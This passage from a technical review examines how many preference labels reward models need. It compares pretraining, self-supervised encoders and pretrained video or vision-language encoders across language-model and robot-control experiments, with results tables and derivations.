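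The source of the upstream labels also matters. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 84.4% on RewardBench after training on 800,000 comparisons from Stack Exchange, compared with 77.0% when the same number came from Reddit and 69.0% when they came from Quora. Training only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board gave 83.3%, so much of what the model learned about good answers applied to other subjects.

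Upstream data can also correct a bias toward longer answers, but slowly. Early in training, Wang and colleagues' model was right on 82% of pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the pairs where people preferred the shorter answer then rose with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, while accuracy on the others stayed about the same. A few target labels are unlikely to correct the bias in this way. Increasing model size also doesn't remove every error that comes from the base model, since some differences in values grow with size and some effects of the random seed persist.

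### Why tens of labels are sometimes enough

The 2,000-comparison threshold seems incompatible with the five preferences in Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' robot tasks, or the 12 examples that brought an activation reward model close to its best result. Several differences between the experiments could explain this, and researchers have tested some more than others.

Gao and colleagues trained whole language models, whereas many of the successes with few labels trained much less of the model. The large-sample approximation for comparisons gives a squared error of about $4d/n$, where $d$ is the effective dimension and $n$ is the number of comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, the squared error is 1 if fine-tuning has an effective dimension of 500, but 0.04 if the effective dimension is 20. Sun and colleagues tested directly whether this difference explains the need for fewer labels by comparing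 frozen and fine-tuned predictors, and their results support it. A small head can also represent a fairly broad reward, as the heads Li and colleagues trained on captions do, although they used thousands of constructed pairs.

Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Aouad and colleagues also trained every weight and used a broad measure of quality. If their models were evenly spaced along the $\sqrt{\log M}$ axis, about three of the ten in each fit had at most 2,000 comparisons. If the gold reward had stayed flat up to that point and then risen in a straight line, the best-fitting line would have an $R^2$ of about 0.96. The smallest proxy's fit has an $R^2$ of 0.992, which makes such a threshold unlikely. The largest proxy's $R^2$ of 0.972 is less decisive.

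The main difference between their proxies and Gao and colleagues' is that theirs are much newer. The smallest has 0.6 billion parameters, fewer than some of the GPT-3 models that stayed near chance, so size doesn't explain the different results. Better pretraining is a plausible explanation, since the choice of base model made a large difference in Ahrabian and colleagues' experiments. But the prompts, the gold reward model and the number of comparisons per prompt also changed. Testing the effect of newer base models would require training old and new ones on identical comparisons.

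The number of labels needed probably also depends on how broad the criterion is. Ten error-free comparisons can distinguish at most $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible rewards. That may be enough to find out which of a few features a person cares about, but not to learn what makes a good response to any request. A new reward head has to learn the whole criterion from the labels. In *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*, the prompt also asks about the criterion in words, so the examples only have to refine a judgment the model can already attempt.

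*Towards Spec Learning* (2026) gives some indirect evidence about breadth. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma model turned 10 to 50 preference pairs into a written specification for guiding responses. A Gemma judge compared the results with those of DPO, which trains the language model directly on preferences. Averaged over seven datasets, the specification won 64% of comparisons with 10 pairs and 62% with 50, so the extra pairs brought no clear benefit. It won 71% to 79% of comparisons on a mathematics dataset, but only 29% to 52% on Anthropic's broad dataset of helpful and harmless responses. The datasets differ in more than breadth, and the Gemma judge may favour a specification written by a Gemma model.

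None of these experiments varied only the breadth of the criterion being judged. A new experiment could use the same encoder and response pairs, with one gold reward model labeling the pairs for a single criterion, such as factual accuracy, and another labeling them for overall quality. Training a frozen and a fine-tuned predictor on 20 to 10,000 labels of each kind, with an old and a new base model, would show how much breadth, fine-tuning and the choice of base model each contribute to the threshold.

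## Simulated control tasks with self-supervised encoders

A reward model for chatbot responses usually starts from an existing language model. Simulated robots often have no such starting point, because their input is a list of joint angles, speeds and positions specific to one robot. (Encoders trained on internet images and video can help when the input comes from a camera.) But the robot produces plenty of unlabeled experience, which researchers use for self-supervised learning, in which the training target comes from the data itself. For example, a network can learn to predict the robot's next state from its current state and action. If the features it learns for this prediction also determine the reward, fewer labeled comparisons should be enough to learn the reward.

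### Learning from pairs of clips

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, describe the training loop that many later methods build on.

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps without a task. Its reward is the logarithm of the distance between its current state and one of the most similar states it has already visited, so it earns more by reaching unfamiliar states.
2. Software picks pairs of short clips from the agent's experience, and a teacher says which clip in each pair is better. The software can favour pairs whose outcome the reward predictor is unsure of, or pairs on which three separately trained predictors disagree.
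3. The predictors train on all the comparisons so far with the Bradley-Terry loss. A clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards of its steps.
4. The software relabels old experience, which means it recalculates the reward of every stored step with the new predictors.
5. The agent trains on the relabelled steps and collects new ones, and the loop returns to step 2.

Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that learn only from recent behaviour. These work better with a changing reward but need far more experience. PEBBLE reuses old steps, so it relabels them as the reward predictor improves. Otherwise, a step from early in training would keep the score that an early, inaccurate predictor gave it. On a four-legged walking task, relabelling improved results considerably, and exploration improved them further.

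PEBBLE pretrains the agent's behaviour through exploration, but its reward predictor still starts from random weights. Exploration reduces the labels needed because it gives the teacher better clips to compare than the random movements of an untrained robot.

Most of these experiments use a scripted teacher instead of a person, so researchers can count labels exactly, repeat each experiment ten times and measure the agent's true return. However, a scripted teacher answers correctly even when two clips are almost identical, which a person can't do.

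### Pretraining on images, other tasks and bad behaviour

*Deep TAMER* (2018) describes an early use of a frozen encoder with live human feedback. The researchers trained a convolutional autoencoder on screens from the Atari game Bowling. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the picture from them, so it needs no labels. They then froze the encoder, the half that compresses, and used the trainer's feedback to adjust only a small network on top of it. About 15 minutes of feedback were enough to train a good player. Reconstruction can miss features that matter for reward because it gives every pixel equal importance, so an autoencoder can reproduce most of a screen accurately and still leave out a small ball.

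Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, pretrained the whole reward predictor on comparisons from ten other tasks. The tasks came from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening drawers. Their method looks for starting weights $\psi$ that a single gradient step can adapt to any of the ten tasks:

$$\min_\psi \sum_{i=1}^{10} L_i\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L_i(\psi)\big).$$

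Here $L_i$ is the preference loss on task $i$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. On a new task, the predictor restarts from $\psi$ whenever new comparisons arrive and refits to all of them. Continuing from the latest weights worked less well.

The agents solved almost all of six new tasks with close to 100% success, using a twentieth of the comparisons that Lee and colleagues had used for PEBBLE. PEBBLE had needed up to 50,000 comparisons on some tasks, and a twentieth of that is still 2,500. The method also used comparisons from the ten earlier tasks, generated from known reward functions, so it moves much of the labelling to those tasks.

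The earlier tasks also influenced what the new reward favoured. A robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it, and PEBBLE made some progress on this task with human comparisons. Hejna and Sadigh say the pretrained predictor instead encouraged the agent to grasp the handle first, and that pretraining constrained the reward too much here. They expect training from scratch to work better when a new task differs greatly from the earlier ones.

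Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, instead pretrain the reward predictor on bad behaviour. Their method, SDP, collects 50,000 steps from an agent that acts at random and labels every step with the lowest possible reward. After this pretraining, the agent trains briefly so that the teacher sees new behaviour. Konyushkova and colleagues used a similar shortcut when they counted unlabelled episodes as failures.

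Adding SDP to four preference-learning methods on nine tasks significantly improved either the final result or the speed of learning in 23 of the 36 combinations, and never made either significantly worse. But since every pretraining label is the same, a network can fit them all by always giving the same output. SDP therefore teaches the predictor that random movement earns little reward, but does not specifically train it to learn features that distinguish good behaviour from mediocre.

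### Predicting the next state

REED pretrains the reward predictor's encoder. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022) introduced the method, and *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) added camera images and more comparison methods.

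The network encodes the state and the action separately. For a simulated two-legged walker, it encodes the state as 20 numbers and the action as 10. Three further layers combine these encodings into 256 features. One linear layer uses these features to predict the encoding of the next state, and another uses them to predict the reward.

Let $\hat y$ be the predicted encoding of the next state and $y$ the encoding of the state that actually followed, both compressed to a few numbers. Metcalf and colleagues tried two losses for this temporal-consistency task:

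$$L_{\text{distillation}} = -\cos(\hat y, y), \qquad L_{\text{contrastive}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\hat y, y)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\hat y, y_k)/\tau}}.$$

The cosine is 1 when two encodings point in the same direction. The distillation loss only requires the prediction to match the true next state, while the contrastive loss requires the network to pick that state out from a set of candidates $y_k$. With $\tau = 0.005$, the value used in the experiments, a candidate whose cosine is 0.01 higher than another's is 7.4 times as likely.

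The encoder can trivially minimize the distillation loss by giving the same output for every state, which makes every prediction perfect. This happened on Meta-World tasks when the input was a list of coordinates, because those states are very similar. The contrastive loss discourages identical outputs, since they make it impossible to tell the candidates apart.

REED alternates between training on this task and training on the comparisons. For the walker, the encoder trains every 20,000 steps on all the experience stored so far. REED then copies the encoder's weights into the reward predictor and chooses new pairs of clips for the teacher to compare. The predictor trains on these comparisons, and the PEBBLE loop continues. The preference loss also adjusts the encoder, so it is never frozen.

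With a budget of 50 labels, the teacher compares five pairs in each of ten sessions. Fifty pairs of 50-step clips contain at most 5,000 steps, while the agent has stored roughly 200,000 steps by the last session. The encoder therefore learns mostly from experience that the teacher never sees.

### Did 50 labels match 500?

The later paper's abstract reports that, on three locomotion tasks, REED with 50 labels matched existing methods with 500, and recovered 83% and 66% of the performance of agents trained on the true reward, against 38% and 21%. The table gives the underlying results. A score of 1 means the same return as an agent trained on the true reward. Scores are averaged over the whole training run, so an agent that learns faster than the one trained on the true reward can score above 1.

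| Task | PEBBLE, 50 labels | REED (distillation), 50 labels | REED (contrastive), 50 labels | PEBBLE, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Four-legged walker | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Running cheetah | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

On the four-legged walker, REED with the contrastive loss reached 83%, compared with 38% for PEBBLE with 50 labels. On the two-legged walker, REED with the distillation loss reached 66%, compared with 21% for the same baseline. Neither version of REED achieved both the 83% and the 66%. The later paper's main table lists 0.83 for a different method, Meta-Reward-Net, and only 0.31 for contrastive REED. But that paper's appendix and the 2022 paper both list 0.83 for contrastive REED, so the main table probably contains a mistake.

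REED with 50 labels matched or beat PEBBLE with 500 only on the four-legged walker. PEBBLE's results at other budgets give a better estimate of the saving. On the cheetah, PEBBLE scored 0.71 with 200 labels, about the same as contrastive REED with 50. On the two-legged walker, REED's 0.66 with 50 labels fell between PEBBLE's 0.59 with 250 and 0.74 with 500. On the four-legged walker, PEBBLE needed 1,000 labels to reach 0.86. PEBBLE therefore needed about 4 times as many labels as REED on the cheetah, 5 to 10 times as many on the two-legged walker, and up to about 20 times as many on the four-legged one.

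These estimates are rough because results varied a lot between the ten runs. Contrastive REED did slightly worse on the cheetah with 100 labels (0.64) than with 50 (0.70), presumably by chance. The choice of baseline matters too. With 500 labels, RUNE, a method that explores where the reward is uncertain, scored 1.10 on the four-legged walker, better than REED with 50 labels, but only 0.61 on the cheetah.

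REED also helped less when Metcalf and colleagues added it to a version of Christiano and colleagues' method. With 50 labels, the score rose from 0.51 to 0.58 on the two-legged walker and fell slightly on the cheetah. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that these agents learned slowly and so collected less varied experience for the encoder.

### What the ablations show

REED encodes states and actions separately, which the original reward network doesn't do, so it changes the network's architecture as well as its training. Metcalf and colleagues tested the new network without the prediction task. They concluded that the new architecture alone made no meaningful difference, but their results support this only for locomotion.

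| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | New network only | REED (contrastive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Four-legged walker | 500 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.10 |
| Pressing a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Sweeping a block into a hole | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

On both robot-arm tasks, the new network alone did better than full REED, so the prediction task can't explain the improvement over PEBBLE. With 10,000 labels, REED was slightly ahead on sweeping and slightly behind on the button. The researchers did not run this test with 50 labels, where REED's advantage on locomotion was most striking.

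Another ablation tested whether the choice of self-supervised task matters. The agents worked from camera images, and the alternative task trained the encoder to give similar features for an image and a slightly altered copy of it. This task uses the same unlabelled experience but involves no actions or motion. The table gives scores averaged over budgets from 50 to 1,000 labels, with the distillation loss for both tasks.

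| Task | PEBBLE | Altered images | REED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Four-legged walker | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Running cheetah | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Matching altered images produced about a third of REED's gain on the two-legged walker, 60% on the four-legged walker and nearly all of the small gain on the cheetah. Predicting motion helped most clearly when labels were scarce. With 50 labels, matching altered images left the two-legged walker's score at 0.06, while REED raised it to 0.18. These scores are still low, and no method trained the cheetah to run well from images.

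### When predicting motion helps a reward generalise

A standard reward predictor scores each state and action on its own. Suppose the teacher dislikes a clip in which the walker leans forward, pushes off too hard and falls. A different posture and push can lead to the same fall, but the raw numbers may be very different, so the predictor would need another label. Training an encoder to predict the next state encourages similar features for the two cases, because they lead to similar results. One comparison then provides information about both. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people judge outcomes more than individual actions, which would make these features a good match for human preferences.

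Some evidence suggests that the resulting rewards generalise. Metcalf and colleagues froze the reward predictors and used them to train new agents from scratch. When the predictor had been trained with REED and at least 200 labels, new agents on the four-legged task did as well as or better than the agents that had trained alongside it. On the two-legged task, new agents usually did slightly worse, which suggests that the predictor overfit somewhat to the first agent's experience.

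The argument fails when the reward depends on something that doesn't affect motion. Suppose a person wants the robot to leave a cup alone while a lamp is on, and the lamp switches on and off at random. The lamp doesn't move the robot or help predict the next state, so pretraining doesn't teach the encoder to represent it. The lamp corresponds to the omitted feature $u$ in the earlier calculation. Because REED doesn't freeze its encoder, comparisons can still teach it to track the lamp, but the encoder then needs labels to learn a feature that pretraining was supposed to provide.

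The two losses differ in whether they train the encoder to record a fixed property, such as the colour of a cup. Colour does not affect how a cup moves, so the distillation loss does not train the encoder to record it. With the contrastive loss, colour can be useful, because if the cup is red now, the network can reject every candidate next state with a blue cup. The encoder may then keep the colour but learn little about motion. Something similar seems to have happened on Meta-World, where the goal's position is part of the state and differs between episodes, so the network can often find the right next state just by matching the goal. Metcalf and colleagues give this as the reason for REED's small gains there.

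The benchmark tasks mostly reward speed, posture and distance to a target, which are closely tied to motion. These tasks therefore favour REED, and its reduction in the number of labels needed may not carry over to preferences about appearance, tidiness or which object the robot picks up.

### Saving labels without a new encoder

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) reduced the number of comparisons needed by getting more training data from each one. If a teacher prefers one 50-step clip to another, the preference probably still holds when a few steps are trimmed from either end. Cutting both clips to 45 steps gives six possible starting points for each, so one comparison yields 36 slightly different training pairs. These pairs overlap heavily and contain much less information than 36 new comparisons, but they make the predictor less dependent on the exact timing of a clip.

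SURF also uses pseudo-labels for pairs that the teacher hasn't compared, with a confidence threshold of 99% or 99.9%, much stricter than the 80% that He and colleagues used for language. On a window-opening task, SURF matched training on the true reward with 400 comparisons, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. On the two-legged walker with 100 comparisons, trimming and pseudo-labels each helped, and using both helped most. Augmenting the data by adding random noise to the states made results worse.

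Metcalf and colleagues compared SURF with REED directly. With 50 labels, SURF scored 0.47 on the two-legged walker, 0.48 on the four-legged walker and 0.55 on the cheetah. SURF's gain over PEBBLE was more than half of REED's best gain on the two-legged walker and the cheetah, and about a fifth of it on the four-legged walker. On the robot-arm tasks, the two methods were about equal with 10,000 labels. REED's features thus seem to help on locomotion, but much of the reduction in labels is possible without them. The two methods could also be combined, since SURF changes the training pairs and REED changes the encoder.

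### Mistaken labels and human teachers

Metcalf and colleagues also ran the methods with 50 labels from a scripted teacher that reversed 10% of its answers, or about five. Contrastive REED's score on the four-legged walker fell from 0.83 to 0.49, while PEBBLE's stayed about the same (0.38 and 0.40), so REED's advantage shrank from 0.45 to 0.09. It also shrank on the two-legged walker, from 0.41 to 0.22, and on the cheetah, from 0.35 to 0.25. These results suggest the opposite of the paper's claim that REED's benefits are especially large when labels contain mistakes.

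People also cannot judge some pairs of clips because the two look identical. Hejna and Sadigh found that this often happened when they chose pairs on which the predictors disagreed, although that is a sensible way to get informative labels from a program. They let users skip such pairs and chose more of the pairs at random. Users found the pairs easier to judge with the pretrained predictor than with PEBBLE, probably because the pretrained predictor led the robot to interact with objects early on, which made the clips more distinct.

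Hejna and Sadigh also trained agents in simulation and moved them to a physical robot arm. On average, the arm pushed a block to within 6 centimetres of one goal and 19 centimetres of another, compared with 17 and 28 centimetres for PEBBLE.

Human teachers can also correct a flaw in the benchmark's reward. An agent trained on the standard walking reward got the maximum score while walking on one leg, so a scripted teacher based on that reward would not have corrected the gait. Lee and colleagues used 200 of their own comparisons to train the same robot to walk on both legs.

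The test of SDP had the most participants. Muslimani and Taylor recruited 16 people, 12 of whom had a background in AI. Participants taught a simulated cart to balance a pole with 48 comparisons or a pendulum to swing upright with 40. On both tasks, SDP did significantly better than PEBBLE in final performance or speed of learning. The researchers chose these tasks because they need few labels, but a session still took 1 to 1.5 hours.

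Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their method on people other than the authors. Of those that did, only 41% included non-experts. They also cite a later study by Metcalf and others in which preference-learning methods performed differently with human and simulated teachers. In 2022, Metcalf and colleagues named a user study as a next step for REED, but the experiments in their follow-up paper again used only scripted teachers.

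## Rewards from pretrained image and video encoders

The encoders in Metcalf and colleagues' experiments learned from the robot's own movements. When a robot works from a camera, researchers can instead use an encoder trained on internet pictures or on video of people, and can sometimes get a reward from it without a head. They can reward the robot as its view gets closer to a picture of the finished task or to a sentence describing the goal. They can also train a video model on good attempts and reward behaviour to which it assigns a high probability. Stronger video encoders and vision-language reward models have since replaced the best-known of these methods, which date from 2022 and 2023.

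### Reward as a change in distance

Let $d(o)$ be the distance between an encoder's features for a camera frame $o$ and its features for a goal picture. The reward for one step is how much this distance shrinks, $d(o_t) - d(o_{t+1})$.

Suppose a robot is putting a cup on a shelf, and five successive frames have distances to the goal of 10, 7, 4, 6 and 1. Each reward is the decrease in distance from one frame to the next, so the four rewards are 3, 3, −2 and 5. The cup slipped before the fourth frame, which is why the third reward is negative. The rewards add up to 9, the first distance minus the last, regardless of the distances in between. A robot therefore gains no total reward by opening a door and closing it again.

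The reward is useful only if the distance falls fairly steadily as the task proceeds. Otherwise the robot can get stuck before finishing the task, at a point where every small movement increases the distance.

### How VIP learns such a distance

In *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) trained an encoder to have this property. Their method, VIP, learns from videos of people, using a training loss derived from a reinforcement learning problem.

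1. Treat each clip as an attempt to reach its last frame, $g$. Every frame earns a reward $r$ of −1, except the goal frame, which earns 0. The value $V(o;g)$ is the total future reward from frame $o$, with each later step discounted by a factor $\gamma$, so it measures how many steps remain. With $\gamma = 0.98$, the value is −1 one step before the goal and −9.1 ten steps before it.
2. Look for the behaviour that earns the most reward without straying far from what people did in the videos. Nobody can solve this problem directly, because the videos do not record the people's actions.
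3. Replace the problem with its dual, an equivalent problem in which the unknown is the value function instead of the behaviour. If each action has only one possible result, the actions drop out:

$$\min_V\; (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(o_0;g)] + \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,r + \gamma V(o';g) - V(o;g)}\big].$$

Here $o_0$ is a clip's first frame, and $o$ and $o'$ are neighbouring frames. The exponent is zero when a frame's value agrees with the value of the frame after it.

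4. Set $V(o;g) = -d(o)$, so that the encoder itself defines the value. The encoder has to maximise the expression that $V$ minimises, which flips the signs. Moving the minus sign inside the logarithm then gives an upper bound that is easier to train on:

$$L = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[d(o_0)] + \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,1 + \gamma d(o') - d(o)}\big].$$

(The paper prints the two distances in the exponent with opposite signs, but its own derivation leads to this form.)

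The first term pulls the first frame of a clip towards the goal frame. The second term grows when $d_t < 1 + \gamma d_{t+1}$, where $d_t$ is the distance from frame $t$ to the goal, so it keeps each frame about one step further from the goal than the frame after it. If the two sides were equal for every frame, the distance would equal the discounted number of steps left.

The same loss can be written as

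$$L = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \frac{e^{-d(o_0)}}{\big(\mathbb{E}\,e^{\,1+\gamma d(o')-d(o)}\big)^{1/(1-\gamma)}}\right],$$

which has the form of a contrastive loss like the one in REED. The numerator contains the pair that training pulls together. Ordinary time-contrastive learning pulls neighbouring frames together and pushes distant ones apart. VIP pulls together the first and last frames, which are as far apart in time as possible, and no term pushes the middle frames away directly. They spread out because every step has to cost about one unit. In a small test on robot demonstrations, Ma and colleagues found that the ordinary loss left many local minima in the distance, while VIP's distance fell smoothly.

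VIP was trained on part of Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of everyday activities, without text descriptions or reward labels. But its loss assumes that the people in each clip were working towards the clip's last frame.

### Twenty demonstrations on a physical robot

The closest comparison is the R3M encoder, which Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) trained on the same video collection. Its loss combines ordinary time-contrastive learning with a task that matches clips to written descriptions and a penalty that keeps the features sparse. A robot arm in a student's apartment learned five household tasks by copying 20 demonstrations of each. It succeeded in 56% of trials using the frozen R3M encoder, compared with 24% using features from the image-and-caption model CLIP. This experiment involved no reward, and Nair and colleagues left the use of R3M as a reward to future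 work.

Ma and colleagues tested R3M as a reward alongside VIP on four tasks, again with about 20 demonstrations each. Plain copying gives every demonstrated action equal weight, while their alternative weights each action by $e^{\tau R}$, where $R$ is the encoder's reward and $\tau$ is a constant, so the robot learns most from moments of visible progress. The table shows success rates over ten trials.

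| Task | VIP, weighted | VIP, plain copying | R3M, weighted | R3M, plain copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a drawer | 100% | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Pushing a bottle | 90% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Placing a melon | 60% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Folding a towel | 90% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The first two columns use the same features and demonstrations, so the difference between them comes from the reward, which raised successes from 13 of 40 trials to 34. With only ten trials per row, some differences could be chance (such as 9 against 5), but the difference in totals is clear. R3M's reward helped with the drawer and perhaps the bottle, but not with the two harder tasks, so features can be good for copying demonstrations without giving a good distance for rewards. Pretraining also mattered. When the encoder was trained with VIP's loss on the 20 demonstrations alone, the robot never succeeded, and its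 safety system stopped nearly every attempt.

This is an easy test of a reward, because all the episodes were demonstrations and the robot never searched for behaviour that scored higher. Ma and colleagues ran a harder test in a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks and three camera positions. A planner tried many action sequences in the simulator and chose those with the highest reward. With VIP, it solved about 30% of the tasks, and 44% when it tried more sequences at each step. With the other encoders, trying more sequences often lowered the success rate. Gao and colleagues measured this kind of overoptimisation in language models.

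### Goals in words

Writing a sentence that describes a goal takes seconds, whereas making a goal picture requires staging the finished task. CLIP can compare a camera frame with a sentence, but its training captions describe single images and contain no information about progress.

In *LIV*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) added this information by training on VIP's loss and CLIP's loss together. They proved that VIP's loss turns into CLIP's if a clip is just its last frame repeated and a sentence replaces the goal picture. They started from CLIP's weights and trained on 90,000 video segments of people in kitchens, each with a short description.

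They then used the similarity to a sentence as the reward for a planner in two simulated environments. The table gives success rates before and after fine-tuning on data from each environment.

| Encoder | Kitchen | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0% | 18.2% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with CLIP's loss | 3.2% | 30.7% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with LIV's loss | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| LIV | 1.3% | 29.7% |
| LIV, fine-tuned with LIV's loss | 20.0% | 55.2% |

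Without fine-tuning, the language reward was almost useless in the simulated kitchen. Fine-tuning used 12,500 steps of demonstrations in the kitchen and a million random steps in Meta-World, all with text descriptions. The Meta-World descriptions came from the simulator's exact state, so a developer with a physical robot would have to get such descriptions from people.

A larger CLIP model can sometimes work without fine-tuning. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos et al., 2023) trained a simulated humanoid by rewarding it only for the similarity between its picture and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". No one labelled any episodes for the reward. The humanoid learned five of eight poses, including the splits and the lotus position, with a 100% success rate as judged by one of the researchers.

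On the kneeling task, agents always succeeded when trained with the largest CLIP model publicly available at the time, and never with three smaller ones. The rewards' agreement with human labels had improved smoothly with model size, so it was little help in predicting the size at which agents would begin to succeed. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) describes a similar use of unmodified CLIP models to train a single agent on thousands of language goals.

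### The likelihood of a video

Neither kind of similarity takes account of how the robot moved between frames. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, used movement directly. Their method, VIPER, trains a model to predict the next frame in videos of experts, and then gives the agent the reward

$$r_t = \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{t-k}, \ldots, x_t) + \beta\, r_t^{\text{explore}}.$$

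The first term is high when the agent's next frame would probably follow in an expert's video. The second term rewards exploration, and the agent's behaviour collapsed without it. The most probable sequence can be very unlike a typical one. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 600 heads.

The same problem can lead to agents being rewarded for standing still. Suppose an expert's arm stays still in 95% of pairs of neighbouring frames. Keeping still then earns $\log 0.95$, or −0.05, at each step, while a correct movement earns at most $\log 0.05$, or −3.0. Something like this happened on six simulated robot-arm tasks, where the agents rarely moved until Escontrela and colleagues trained the model on every fourth frame.

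VIPER performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward in 15 simulated control tasks and seven Atari games. It outperformed them on the robot-arm tasks because the true reward came only at the end of a long sequence. However, the expert videos for the control tasks and games came from agents that had trained on the true reward, with only the best 50 or 100 of 1,000 episodes kept per task. VIPER can therefore do without target labels only because someone has already solved the task and selected good attempts.

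### Newer video encoders

Some later work trains vision-language models to output a progress score. Other work still compares features, but uses stronger video encoders or applies them for a different purpose.

In *Robotic Offline RL from Internet Videos via Value-Function Pre-Training*, Bhateja, Guo and colleagues (2023) also learned values from Ego4D, but they fit each frame's value to the value of the next frame instead of using a contrastive loss. They continued training on data from many robot tasks and then on ten demonstrations of the target task. On a physical arm, their system handled new objects and distractions better than VIP did. Its reward is 1 for the last three steps of each demonstration and doesn't come from the encoder. The pretrained encoder instead gives the robot's own value function a better starting point.

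*SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares whole attempts instead of single frames. The robot makes a batch of attempts, and the simulator reports which ones succeeded. V-JEPA 2, an encoder pretrained on large amounts of video, turns each attempt into a vector. SRPO groups the successful attempts into clusters and measures the squared distance from each failure to the nearest cluster centre. Successes get a reward of 1, and failures get a reward between 0 and 1 that increases as this distance shrinks. For example, if three failures have distances of 2, 4 and 6 and the conversion uses a logistic curve, their rewards are 0.77, 0.50 and 0.23. A failure that looks like a success can mislead the robot about which failures were better, but its reward is always lower than a real success's.

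With one demonstration per task, the robot's control model initially succeeded 48.9% of the time on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. SRPO raised this to 99.2%. SimpleVLA-RL, which uses the same kinds of input but rewards only success, reached 96.9%, so most of the gain does not require a progress reward. The progress reward helped most on the longest tasks, where SRPO reached 98.6% and SimpleVLA-RL 91.7%. SRPO still needs the simulator to label every attempt as a success or failure, and with a physical robot, an expert would have to supply those labels.

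The choice of encoder affected the reward. On successful attempts, the correlation between estimated progress and time was 0.998 with V-JEPA 2, 0.957 with the general-purpose encoder ImageBind, and 0.125 with raw pixels. Fei and colleagues had selected attempts that progressed steadily, which makes high correlations easier to get. They also measured how well the rewards separate successes from failures, with conflicting results. V-JEPA 2 scored ten times as high as ImageBind on one measure but barely higher than raw pixels on another (0.572 to 0.548). In training, the robot's success rate stalled at about 85% with ImageBind's reward but not with V-JEPA 2's.

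### A benchmark in which pretraining did not help

Schneider, Krug and colleagues presented contrary evidence in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 2024). In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns a dynamics model, which predicts how its internal state will change after an action, and a reward model, which predicts the reward in each state. It uses both to plan or to practise on imagined experience. In two such algorithms, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, the researchers replaced most of the image encoder with a frozen pretrained one, followed by a trainable linear layer. They tried CLIP, R3M, VIP and several other encoders on ten simulated tasks.

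In most cases, encoders trained from scratch learned as fast as the pretrained ones or faster. They also did better with colours, sizes or objects absent from training, where broad pretraining should help most. Even an encoder pretrained on pictures of the same tasks did worse than one trained from scratch.

Results on a pendulum task suggest that agents with pretrained encoders may have performed poorly because they predicted reward inaccurately. Dynamics models were about as accurate with pretrained encoders as with encoders trained from scratch, and dynamics errors had little relation to how well agents performed (a correlation of −0.22, which could be chance). Errors in predicted reward were more strongly related to performance, with a correlation of −0.66. The encoders trained from scratch gave similar features to states with similar rewards, while the pretrained encoders mixed high-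 and low-reward states. The correlation doesn't prove that reward errors caused the poor performance, and one pretrained encoder had low reward errors but still performed poorly.

The benchmark's agents received the true reward throughout 3 to 5 million steps of training, so it doesn't test learning from few labels. With that many labels, the earlier calculation of when to fine-tune also favours training the encoder over freezing it. Schneider and colleagues' results therefore don't rule out that pretraining helps with only 20 or 200 labels, but they are evidence against the idea that general visual pretraining usually captures what a reward depends on. An earlier study, *Pretrained Encoders are All You Need*, reported that pretrained image features matched features learned from the game itself on Atari, but it tested them as descriptions of the game's state, not as rewards.

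### Where embedding distances go wrong

Features unrelated to the task can weaken a distance reward or mislead the robot. Suppose a block's position contributes 5 to the distance and an unrelated feature contributes 12. If the two contributions lie along perpendicular directions in the feature space, the total distance is $\sqrt{5^2 + 12^2} = 13$.

The robot can't change the unrelated part if it is the background, for example because someone took the goal picture in different light. Finishing the task then reduces the distance only from 13 to 12. The first half of the block's movement earns a reward of 0.74 and the second half 0.26, so the reward is weakest at the end, where precision usually matters most.

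If the unrelated part is the position of the robot's arm, the robot can easily change it. It can reduce the distance from 13 to 5 by moving its arm to where it is in the goal picture, without touching the block. To finish the task, the robot then has to move its arm away and lose reward, so it may stop where the task merely looks finished.

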